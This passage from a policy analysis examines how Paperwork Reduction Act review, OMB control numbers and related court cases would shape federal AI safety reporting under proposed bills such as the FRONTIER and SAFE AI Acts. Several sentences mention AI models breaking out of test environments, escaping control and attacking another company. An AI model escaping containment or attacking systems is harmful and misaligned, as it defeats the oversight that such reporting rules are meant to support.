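OMB has used the review to block safety information before, when it rejected parts of the Labor Department's rule on chemical warnings. The Center for Effective Government, an advocacy group, points out that disapproval can stop an entire rule if the paperwork is essential to it. The Labor Department's rule had other parts that could survive, but a rule like the one BIS proposed in 2024 consists almost entirely of reporting, so disapproving the reports would leave almost nothing of it.

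A president who wanted stronger AI regulation could use the same powers to help the agency. OIRA could approve the form for three years, grant emergency requests within a day, and attach conditions that made the reports more useful. According to Mechanick, it once approved a Social Security form on the condition that that agency work with it to reduce mistaken payments. It also uses conditions to make agencies adopt common statistical standards. It could require every agency that asked about training compute to count it the same way, or make approval depend on the agency hiring people who could interpret the safety results.

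A president's general view of regulation doesn't reliably predict what OIRA will do with a particular form. The American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026) counted $972.2 billion in net savings from the Trump administration's regulatory changes so far that year, but also a net increase of 56.4 million hours in annual paperwork. An administration that disliked regulating AI might still want compute reports for defense planning, and a badly written form might be rejected even under an administration that favored regulation.

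Approvals can also outlast the administration that granted them. If OIRA approved the form in July 2027 for three years, the approval would expire in July 2030, 18 months into the next presidential term. The new administration could refuse to renew it. If no rule required the reports, it could also suspend the approval earlier for good cause. If a rule did require them, OIRA would have to wait for the renewal and then put any change through a new rulemaking, where developers, outside researchers and the agency could contest it.

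## Penalties and courts when approval is missing

An agency whose approval has expired can still send its form to developers, but it usually can't penalize them for not responding. 44 U.S.C. § 3512 ("Public protection") bars any penalty for failing to comply with a covered collection that doesn't display a valid control number. It also bars penalties if the agency failed to tell people that they don't have to answer a form without a valid number.

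Congress defined "penalty" broadly to cover fines, court judgments for damages or equitable relief, and the loss or denial of a license, grant or other benefit. Equitable relief includes injunctions, so an agency without a control number couldn't avoid the clause by asking a judge to order a developer to answer. OMB's regulation, *Public protection* (eCFR), also bars anyone else from going to court to penalize the developer.

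The regulation has a separate rule for licenses and other benefits. If a company must file a form to get a license and the form lacks a valid number, the agency can't refuse the license just because the company didn't file. It must let the company prove in any other reasonable way that it qualifies. Suppose an agency could block the release of a frontier model until the developer submitted its test results. If approval of the form had lapsed, the developer could let federal testers examine the model instead. But if OMB had disapproved the whole form, the agency would have to license an otherwise qualified developer without asking for further proof on that point. OMB's disapproval could therefore remove a safety condition along with the paperwork, unless a statute itself required developers to submit the results.

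The clause protects a developer only when the number or notice is missing. A developer that receives a properly numbered form can't refuse to answer because the form asks for information already in the developer's system card or takes too long to complete. The clause probably doesn't protect false answers either, because lying to a federal agency is a separate offense from failing to respond.

### When Congress imposes the duty

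Many of the cases on the clause involved people who hadn't filed tax returns. Robert Hicks, an Arizona resident, filed no returns for 1983 through 1986, and a jury convicted him on four counts. He received three years in prison, five years' probation and a $10,000 fine for each count. Hicks argued that he might owe back taxes, but that nobody could fine or imprison him because the Internal Revenue Service had left control numbers off its regulations and expiration dates off its forms.

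In *United States v. Hicks* (1991), Judge Sneed of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, assumed for the sake of argument that the IRS had violated the Paperwork Reduction Act, but still upheld Hicks's conviction for failing to file tax returns. The tax code itself required him to file and made it a crime not to. Sneed reasoned that Congress had passed the Act to restrain agencies, and hadn't meant to give criminals an "all-purpose escape hatch". The criminal provision was also more than 25 years older than the Act, and courts don't readily assume that Congress has repealed a law without saying so.

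*Gossner Foods v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Benson, 1996) is closer to AI reporting because it involved a company and a regulator's form. The court dismissed a food company's challenge to a $71,400 penalty for failing to file toxic chemical reports properly for three years. Gossner had agreed to the penalty in a settlement, then learned about the Paperwork Reduction Act and tried to undo it. The company complained that the EPA had published the control number on a copy of the form at least 16 pages away from the text of the regulation.

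Benson, a federal district judge in Utah, didn't have to decide whether that was close enough, because the statute itself required companies to report and told them to send the information by letter if the EPA never published a form. Gossner would have owed the information even without a form. The penalty stood, although a magistrate judge had called it unusually severe because the company hadn't released any of the chemicals into the environment.

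OMB added the exception for statutory duties to the Code of Federal Regulations in 1995, reasoning that officials could otherwise cancel an act of Congress by neglecting their own paperwork. Three commenters feared that agencies would use the exception to skip review, but forms that carry out a statutory duty still need approval. Courts have kept following *Hicks* since Congress rewrote the Act. In 2009, the Eighth Circuit relied on it to reject another taxpayer's argument as frivolous.

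### When an agency imposes the duty

The result can be very different when Congress lets an agency decide what to ask. In 1986 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) held a lottery for a license to run a cellular network around Portland, Maine. The winner, PortCell, had to show a firm financing commitment, but its letter of credit left out details that an FCC regulation required. The FCC dismissed its application in 1991. Nearly a year later, PortCell pointed out that OMB hadn't approved the filing requirement when PortCell applied.

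The FCC refused to consider an argument made so late and gave the license to a rival, Northeast, which began operating a network in November 1994. Congress amended the clause in 1995 so that people could raise it "at any time" during a proceeding. The FCC reconsidered, took the license away from Northeast and gave it to PortCell.

In *Saco River Cellular, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Ginsburg (1998) upheld that decision for the D.C. Circuit. Northeast had argued that the duty to describe an applicant's finances came from Congress, through the Communications Act. But the Act required only such facts "as the Commission by regulation may prescribe". Congress had only authorized the FCC to ask, so the FCC needed OMB's approval before it could penalize anyone for a poor answer.

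Northeast also argued that the mistake was harmless because OMB had approved the requirement in 1990, before the FCC dismissed PortCell's application. Ginsburg disagreed, reasoning that the Act protects people at the time an agency imposes the paperwork, so later approval couldn't make a defective filing from 1986 punishable.

Ginsburg also distinguished between obtaining the financing and proving it. Only the proof was a collection of information, and the FCC had never found that PortCell lacked the money. He left open whether an agency can punish a company for breaking a separate requirement if the agency learned of the violation only through an unapproved form. Suppose a rule required developers to protect their model weights, and one revealed on an expired form that it hadn't. The agency might be able to fine it for the poor security, so the developer would be safer not answering.

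A duty to test a model is harder to classify than a duty to get a loan. A test mainly produces information, and the Act's definition of burden includes the effort of generating information. A developer could argue that a rule requiring the test is a collection of information, and that the agency can't penalize anyone for skipping it while the approval is missing.

Courts haven't clearly settled whether people can be penalized for ignoring an unapproved reporting requirement that Congress ordered an agency to impose. In *Hicks*, Sneed wrote that people can escape penalties for requests that an agency makes at its own discretion and "without express prior mandate from Congress". That wording suggests a mandate might remove the protection. The Office of Management and Budget (1995) took the opposite view in its proposed regulation, which kept the protection whenever a statute "authorizes, or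 directs, an agency" to impose the collection. One commenter said the case law didn't support this, but OMB kept its position because agencies impose many collections on Congress's orders, and the protection would cover far fewer people without them. Ginsburg adopted OMB's explanation, though the law in his case only authorized the FCC to ask for the information. A court would probably follow OMB, but an agency acting on a direct order from Congress could reasonably argue that the protection doesn't apply.

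### A developer withholds its results

Suppose OIRA approves a form for reporting safety evaluations, and the approval expires on July 31, 2030, because the agency forgot to apply for renewal. In September a developer finds that its new model can break into most of the networks in a hacking test. The form calls for a report by October 15, and the developer sends nothing. OIRA approves the form again in February 2031, and the agency tries to fine the developer $1 million for the missing report. The outcome depends on who imposed the duty:

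| Source of the duty | Can the agency collect the fine? |
|---|---|
| A form sent under a general power to ask questions | No |
| An agency rule requiring developers to report | No |
| A statute ordering the agency to require reports | Probably not |
| A statute ordering developers to report | Yes, for whatever the statute itself requires |

Imposing the duty by rule instead of by form doesn't help the agency here. PortCell's duty also came from a regulation, and the approval in February doesn't apply to a report due in October. But the agency can ask for the September results again once it has a valid number, and the developer can't ignore that request. The agency could also have prepared for a lapse by requiring by rule that each report include any results the developer hasn't already submitted. The next enforceable report would then have to include the hacking test results.

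If the duty comes from a statute, the wording matters. If a law said that each developer "shall submit the results of its hacking tests to the Secretary within 30 days", the developer would have to submit the results with or without a form. If the form also asked for transcripts and the number of attempts, the developer could argue that the agency had added those items, and withhold them until the form was valid again. A law requiring "such results as the Secretary may prescribe" would be much more like the communications statute in PortCell's case, and the developer would probably not have to submit anything in October. Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by listing the required facts and copying the chemical law's instruction to send a letter if there is no form.

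### Suing over OMB's decision

A developer might want to sue before anyone tries to penalize it. If the reporting requirement is in a rule, 44 U.S.C. § 3507(d)(6) bars judicial review of OMB's decision "to approve or not act upon" it. The bar covers complaints that the requirement is burdensome as well as complaints that it is duplicative.

A developer can still challenge the agency's rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies make decisions. A judge might strike down a reporting duty if the agency ignored serious comments about duplication. But the judge would decide whether the agency acted reasonably rather than reapply the Paperwork Reduction Act's tests.

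That bar on review doesn't mention forms that aren't part of a rule, but a company that sued over one would still face several objections. Industry plaintiffs once sued the EPA because it hadn't explained what counted as a reportable "release" of a chemical, which left them unable to estimate the burden. AI developers could make the same complaint about a form that didn't define a training run. According to the plaintiffs' brief, which the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness has posted, the government replied that sovereign immunity barred the claims, that the Act created no private right to sue, and that the EPA had taken no final action. Section 3512 partly supports the second objection, because it describes a defense against a penalty and doesn't mention lawsuits by people who just dislike a form.

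#### When OMB cuts a report back

The bar on review also doesn't mention OMB decisions to reject, change or suspend a collection. In *National Women's Law Center v. Office of Management and Budget*, outside groups successfully challenged a suspension in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces laws against job discrimination, wanted employers to report pay by sex, race and ethnicity. OMB approved a form with these pay questions in September 2016, but OIRA suspended the questions in August 2017, under a new president.

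In its memorandum, OIRA said the EEOC had since released technical specifications that the public hadn't had a chance to comment on and that might have changed the burden estimate. OIRA was also concerned that parts of the form lacked practical utility and were unnecessarily burdensome. In March 2019 the court struck down the suspension because OMB hadn't given a reasoned explanation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Women's Law Center v. OMB*. The court later ordered the EEOC to collect two years of pay data. The government appealed, but the appeals court dismissed the case as moot in 2020 without deciding whether the district court was right.

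The two groups that sued, a women's rights organization and a Latino labor organization, had to show that OMB had injured them. They said they would have used the EEOC's published statistics in their research and advocacy. The court found that they lacked *informational standing*, which requires a statute that entitles the plaintiff to the information. But it let the case go ahead on their claim that losing the data had hampered their work.

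An AI safety group could make a similar claim if OMB suspended a rule requiring developers to publish system cards. The group would have a much weaker case over confidential reports like those BIS proposed in 2024, because it would not have seen them anyway. If OMB approved a rule's reporting requirement but deleted one question, the government might argue that this was still an approval and that no court could review it. If OIRA persuaded the agency by telephone to drop the question before the agency submitted the form, there might be no OMB decision to challenge.

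Even a successful lawsuit can take too long to be much use in AI. In a later order in *National Women's Law Center v. Office of Management and Budget*, the court found that the suspension had lasted 553 days and extended the three-year approval by the same amount so that the EEOC didn't lose that time. If an AI reporting requirement were suspended for that long, an extension wouldn't make up for the year and a half of warnings about new models that officials had missed.

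### How much leverage a developer has

A developer has the most leverage when an agency has made a mistake. The approval may have expired, or the agency may have sent seven letters without realizing that OMB would presume they covered an entire industry. If the duty doesn't come from a statute, the developer can refuse to answer and raise the missing OMB control number later, when the agency tries to punish it. The Act allows this "at any time," but the D.C. Circuit (2003) held that the phrase means during an ongoing proceeding, and that the clause doesn't excuse a company from the usual requirements for getting an FCC order reviewed in court.

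The developer mostly gains time. If the agency had forgotten to renew its approval, OIRA might refuse emergency approval, and the developer could release several models during normal clearance without reporting on any of them.

The agency might get the results sooner by investigating the developer, since the Act doesn't cover investigations of specific companies. The Office of Management and Budget cited a court decision that let the government audit two companies' mineral royalties without approval under the Act. The agency would need separate legal power to demand the documents and some reason to suspect this developer. The developer's refusal to answer an invalid form probably wouldn't be enough.

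Once a form has a valid number, a developer that considers it wasteful can do almost nothing under the Act to resist it. Its best chance to object was during the comment periods, and it can object again when the agency seeks renewal. If a statute directly requires the report, an expired number doesn't protect the developer either. A developer that isn't sure whether its duty comes from the statute or the agency takes a serious risk by not reporting, because a court might not settle the question until after the agency has fined it.

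## How Congress could keep, change or waive the tests

A developer loses its best excuse for not reporting when Congress imposes the duty, so the wording of the AI bills matters. Congress can also decide how far the Paperwork Reduction Act applies to a particular report. If a bill doesn't mention the Act, the three tests stay in force, but a bill could waive the Act completely, waive it for some reports, or change what an agency has to prove. Public debate over the bills has mostly concerned state laws and the power to block models, so the effects of each choice on paperwork are inferences from the wording of the bills and the Act.

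### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues. They introduced it on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9925, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and place developers in three tiers (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

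| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | A public safety framework, a yearly audit, registration, and summaries of internal risks every three months |
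| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier, with reports at least every six months |

The bill counts compute from the original training run together with compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which settles a question that the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal left open. But it doesn't require any report to state the amount of compute. The Under Secretary may set the format of reports and could try to use that power to add a question about compute, though an OIRA reviewer could object that a new question isn't a matter of format.

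The bill requires developers to report much more about safety evaluations. The public report must include every assessment of catastrophic risk that the developer made under its safety framework, with the results. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Only large developers must have a framework, so a developer in the lowest tier might have no assessments to report. Developers can redact secrets from the public version but must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

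Large developers would send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of their assessment of the risks from using unreleased models internally. The bill doesn't require the summary to include test scores, tools or numbers of attempts.

A developer that broke these rules would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. The bill would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets.

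The July bill neither waives nor mentions the Paperwork Reduction Act, so the tests would apply. OMB would have to accept as necessary the reports the bill itself requires, but it could still question anything the Under Secretary added.

The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to issue three sets of regulations, on safety frameworks, outside verifiers and what counts as a major change to a model. It sets the same deadline for the confidential channels for incident reports and internal-risk summaries. If each channel needs only a standard form, the Under Secretary could barely meet that deadline. Drafting might take 45 days, and the fastest normal clearance in the earlier example took 134, for a total of 179. If the process took the average of nine months, the forms would be about three months late.

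A late form could also weaken the duty to report incidents. The bill requires developers to report them "through the mechanism established" by the Under Secretary. If that mechanism didn't exist yet, a developer could argue that it had no way to comply. Congress could prevent this by requiring developers to report by letter in the meantime, as it did in the chemical-reporting law.

### The later bills

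In November 2026 Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not formally joined. On November 19, three other House members published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, and would let states adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Targeted News Service carried the announcement of the draft text on December 2.

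Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the current bills. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. What those evaluators observed directly would probably fall outside the Paperwork Reduction Act. But the bill would also let CAISI require companies to specify limits on how fast their models' capabilities, or the inputs to developing them, could grow. A standard form for stating those limits would need approval, and officials could learn more from it about future training compute than from anything in the July FRONTIER Act.

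Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call "a very, very long wait". Eighteen months is twice the average time for paperwork clearance, so the bill has little need for a waiver to meet its timetable.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a federal license before releasing an advanced model. A lapse in the application form's Paperwork Reduction Act approval would matter more under this bill, because a developer could then seek a license without filling in the form.

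None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The Great American AI Act, the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have overridden them on a large scale. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption of state laws made it harmful overall. Leaving state laws in place adds paperwork, though. Developers might have stopped filing internal-risk summaries with California under the July FRONTIER Act, but the newer bills could leave them filing with both California and the federal government, which makes the duplication test more useful.

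Anthropic has circulated a narrower proposal. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says Politico obtained the confidential draft in October. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. If they found an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, they would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to report it. An evaluator who found such a risk in the first week of a two-month assessment might therefore not have to tell the government for seven weeks or more.

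In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft reflected sensible proposals the company had advocated since June.

### The FCC's disclosure proceeding

The administration has also sought a federal disclosure standard without a new statute. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to list burdensome state AI laws within 90 days. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission then had another 90 days to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. On that timetable, the proceeding was due to begin by early June 2026, but it had produced no binding standard by early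 December.

An FCC standard would also have to pass the three tests, though the commissioners could overrule OIRA if it refused approval. The larger problem is that the FCC may lack the power to impose the standard, because it regulates communication by wire and radio, and training a model in a data center isn't obviously either.

### Keeping the tests

Suppose Congress gives the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to issue a rule requiring developers to report evaluations of unreleased models, and the law doesn't mention the Paperwork Reduction Act. The responsible office has staff from the first day and drafts the rule in 45 days. OIRA's regulatory review of the draft takes 75 days, about the average. The office publishes the proposed rule on day 120 and takes comments for 60 days, until day 180, when the final rule is due. After 30 days of revisions and another 75-day review, the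 office issues the final rule on day 285. If OIRA objected to the reporting requirement during the comment period, it could take until day 345 to decide whether to disapprove the requirement.

The Paperwork Reduction Act causes little of this delay. OIRA's two reviews of the regulation take 150 days, and an executive order on rulemaking requires them. Under that order, agencies with a legal deadline must notify OIRA early and follow the normal procedure as far as practicable. If OIRA finished each review in 15 days, the rule could come out on day 165 with the three tests intact, provided OIRA didn't object to the reporting requirement.

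The office could also request emergency paperwork clearance, since a statutory deadline is one of the accepted grounds. But the Administrative Procedure Act would still require it to take comments on the rule unless it had good cause to skip them, and courts have usually required a better reason than a deadline. Congress could solve this by expressly allowing an interim rule, which the office could combine with emergency clearance.

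If Congress kept the tests, the office would have to explain why it couldn't rely on the summaries that companies send California. Developers and outside researchers could comment on the rule, and again when the office renewed its approval. OIRA could remove excessive questions, but also useful ones.

### Waiving the Act completely

Congress waived the tests almost entirely in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). That law requires hospitals, power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA had to define by rule which companies and incidents the law covered.

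CIRCIA exempts actions to carry out its reporting section from sections 3506(c), 3507, 3508 and 3509 of Title 44. Those sections require the agency to certify a collection, OIRA to review it and OMB to decide whether it is necessary. They also let OMB choose one agency to collect information for several. The exemption therefore removes all three tests and the Act's public notices.

The exemption doesn't list section 3512, which protects people from penalties when a form has no valid control number. A company might therefore argue that it could ignore CISA's form. The argument would probably fail, because Congress removed the process that produces the number and imposed the reporting duty by statute. An AI bill could avoid the question by waiving section 3512 too, or by stating that the reports don't need a number.

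The rulemaking was slow despite the waiver. CISA published its proposal in April 2024, about three weeks after a two-year deadline. It estimated that the rule would cover more than 300,000 organizations, which industry groups and some members of Congress said was too many. CISA then missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and set a new target of May 2026, more than four years after the law passed. An AI rule for a dozen companies should take much less time, but the agency would still have to define the rule's terms, answer comments and get it through OIRA's regulatory review.

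In the 180-day example, a full waiver would save about a month, because the office could close comments after 30 days without waiting for OIRA's 60-day period to comment on the paperwork. It could then publish the final rule on day 255. The waiver would save three months if OIRA would otherwise have objected and used its extra 60 days. It would help more after the final rule was published, because the office could add a question about a new kind of test without months of clearance, as long as the rule itself didn't specify the questions.

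The same freedom would make overreach easier. The office could ask for every internal message about a model without showing OIRA how it would use them. Developers could still sue to challenge such a request, but lawsuits are slow and expensive.

A full waiver would also let the office ask for information it could get elsewhere, unless Congress added a separate protection. CIRCIA, for example, exempts a company from reporting to CISA if it must already give another federal agency substantially similar information within a substantially similar timeframe. The exemption applies only if the two agencies have an agreement and a way to share the reports. It doesn't cover state and European filings, which matter most to AI developers.

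### Waiving it for urgent reports

Congress has also made narrower exceptions to the Paperwork Reduction Act. In 2016 it gave the health secretary the power to waive the Act for voluntary questions during the immediate investigation of a public health emergency, and it exempted audits and investigations by inspectors general.

An AI bill could similarly waive the Paperwork Reduction Act only for the first report of a critical safety incident, where the case for speed is strongest. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August 2026, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language to the FRONTIER Act about containing AI systems. With this waiver, an office could add a question about containment to its incident form within days.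 The fuller report a month later would still need a form that had passed the three tests.

This waiver would not speed up the rule on unreleased models, which would still come out on day 285 or later. If a developer found that an internal model could break into 90 percent of the networks in a controlled test, that would not be an incident, because nothing had gone wrong. Officials would get the faster report only after an incident, such as the model escaping from the test and attacking another company.

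Congress could extend the waiver to reports of any evaluation result that crossed the developer's own danger threshold. That would give officials an earlier warning, but it might encourage developers to set high thresholds. A looser definition, such as any "concerning" result, would let the office treat almost any evaluation result as urgent and avoid the Act's tests.

Congress could also limit how long a waiver lasts. It could, for example, exempt the first evaluation form for two years and then require normal clearance. By then the office would know how many hours the reports took and which answers it had used, so OIRA could review the form using evidence instead of estimates. To keep using the form after the two years, the office would have to begin clearance well before they ended.

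### Changing the tests

Congress could keep OIRA's review but settle some of the questions in advance. For reports on unreleased models, the statute might declare these items necessary:

- the score on each test of a dangerous capability
- the number of attempts, the tools and the safeguards in use
- the time experts spent trying to improve the result
- the total training compute so far, divided by stage

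OIRA could still object to an unclear question or an unreasonable deadline, but it couldn't delete a listed item just because it doubted the item's value. The office could propose additions to the list through the normal procedure. Congress might also end the presumption after three years, so the office would then have to show it had used the answers.

The statute could replace the duplication test with a rule that lets a developer satisfy the federal requirement by sending the office an unredacted copy of a report it had already filed with California or the European Union, plus any listed item the report left out. The developer would supply the copy, so the office wouldn't need an agreement with the other government. The copy would still have to meet the federal deadline. California's 15-day incident report would arrive too late for a 72-hour requirement, though it could serve as the follow-up.

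This approach could also solve the 180-day deadline problem. Congress could order developers to send the listed items by letter from day 180, whether or not the rule was ready. The rule could follow on day 285 with a standard format and definitions. The early letters would be harder to compare, but officials would have the information more than three months sooner.

In the example, the four choices lead to these results:

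| Choice | When reporting starts | Repeating state filings | Public comment | Control over excessive questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the tests | Day 285, or 345 if OIRA objects | The office must justify it | 60 days on the rule, then at each renewal | OIRA and the courts |
| Full waiver | Day 255 | Allowed, unless Congress adds an exception | 30 days on the rule, none on later forms | Mainly the courts |
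| Waiver for urgent reports | Day 285 or 345 | The office must justify it | 60 days on the rule, then at each renewal | OIRA and the courts |
| Changed tests | Day 180 by letter | Developers can send copies | 60 days on the rule and on later additions | Congress for listed items, OIRA for the rest |

The last choice would be the most demanding for Congress. If legislators chose the list badly, developers would have to report useless facts until the presumption ended, and OIRA couldn't correct it. Legislators would also have to agree on technical details such as what counts as an attempt. They could reduce these problems by listing a few broad facts and leaving the definitions to the office.

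### Who would gain from keeping or waiving them

Companies have good reason to want the tests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Software & Information Industry Association worried in 2024 that the Commerce Department would ask for too much, and OIRA gives them an office outside the department to complain to. Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have used similar language. A statement in an announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office praised the bill for sparing smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape".

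The bill might cover some small companies. Suppose a startup with 20 employees downloads an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, then fine-tunes it for legal work with a tiny amount of extra compute. Under the bill, the original training counts toward the new model's total. The startup could argue that it hadn't used that much compute itself, but it would risk penalties of up to $1 million a day. A burden review might lead the Under Secretary to clarify the rule or give such companies a one-line form. Under a full waiver, the startup would depend on the office noticing its comment.

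People who want smaller government have a broader reason to oppose waivers. If Congress exempts AI because it is urgent, other agencies will ask for exemptions for their own urgent subjects, and the Act will apply mostly to unimportant forms. Congress has already made several exceptions, so the concern is realistic. But it is a weaker objection to a waiver that covers only the first 72 hours of an emergency.

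The main argument for waiving the tests is that AI changes quickly. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, argues that companies are writing their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Someone who agrees could reasonably think nine months is too long to wait for clearance of each substantially revised form. A waiver would also stop a White House opposed to AI regulation from deleting questions, as OIRA did when it suspended the questions about employees' pay.

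That protection would be limited, because the Commerce Department is part of the same administration. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, who could ask for very little. Advocates who fear a hostile administration would gain more from a list of required items in the statute than from a waiver.

A waiver would also remove the requirement that an agency plan and fund its use of the reports. The July bill wouldn't fully replace that requirement. The Under Secretary would have to review every report that developers submitted through the two confidential channels, but the fees on large developers would cover only the cost of running the registry. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, said in June that he was seeking more money for CAISI in the 2027 budget (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release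 a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).
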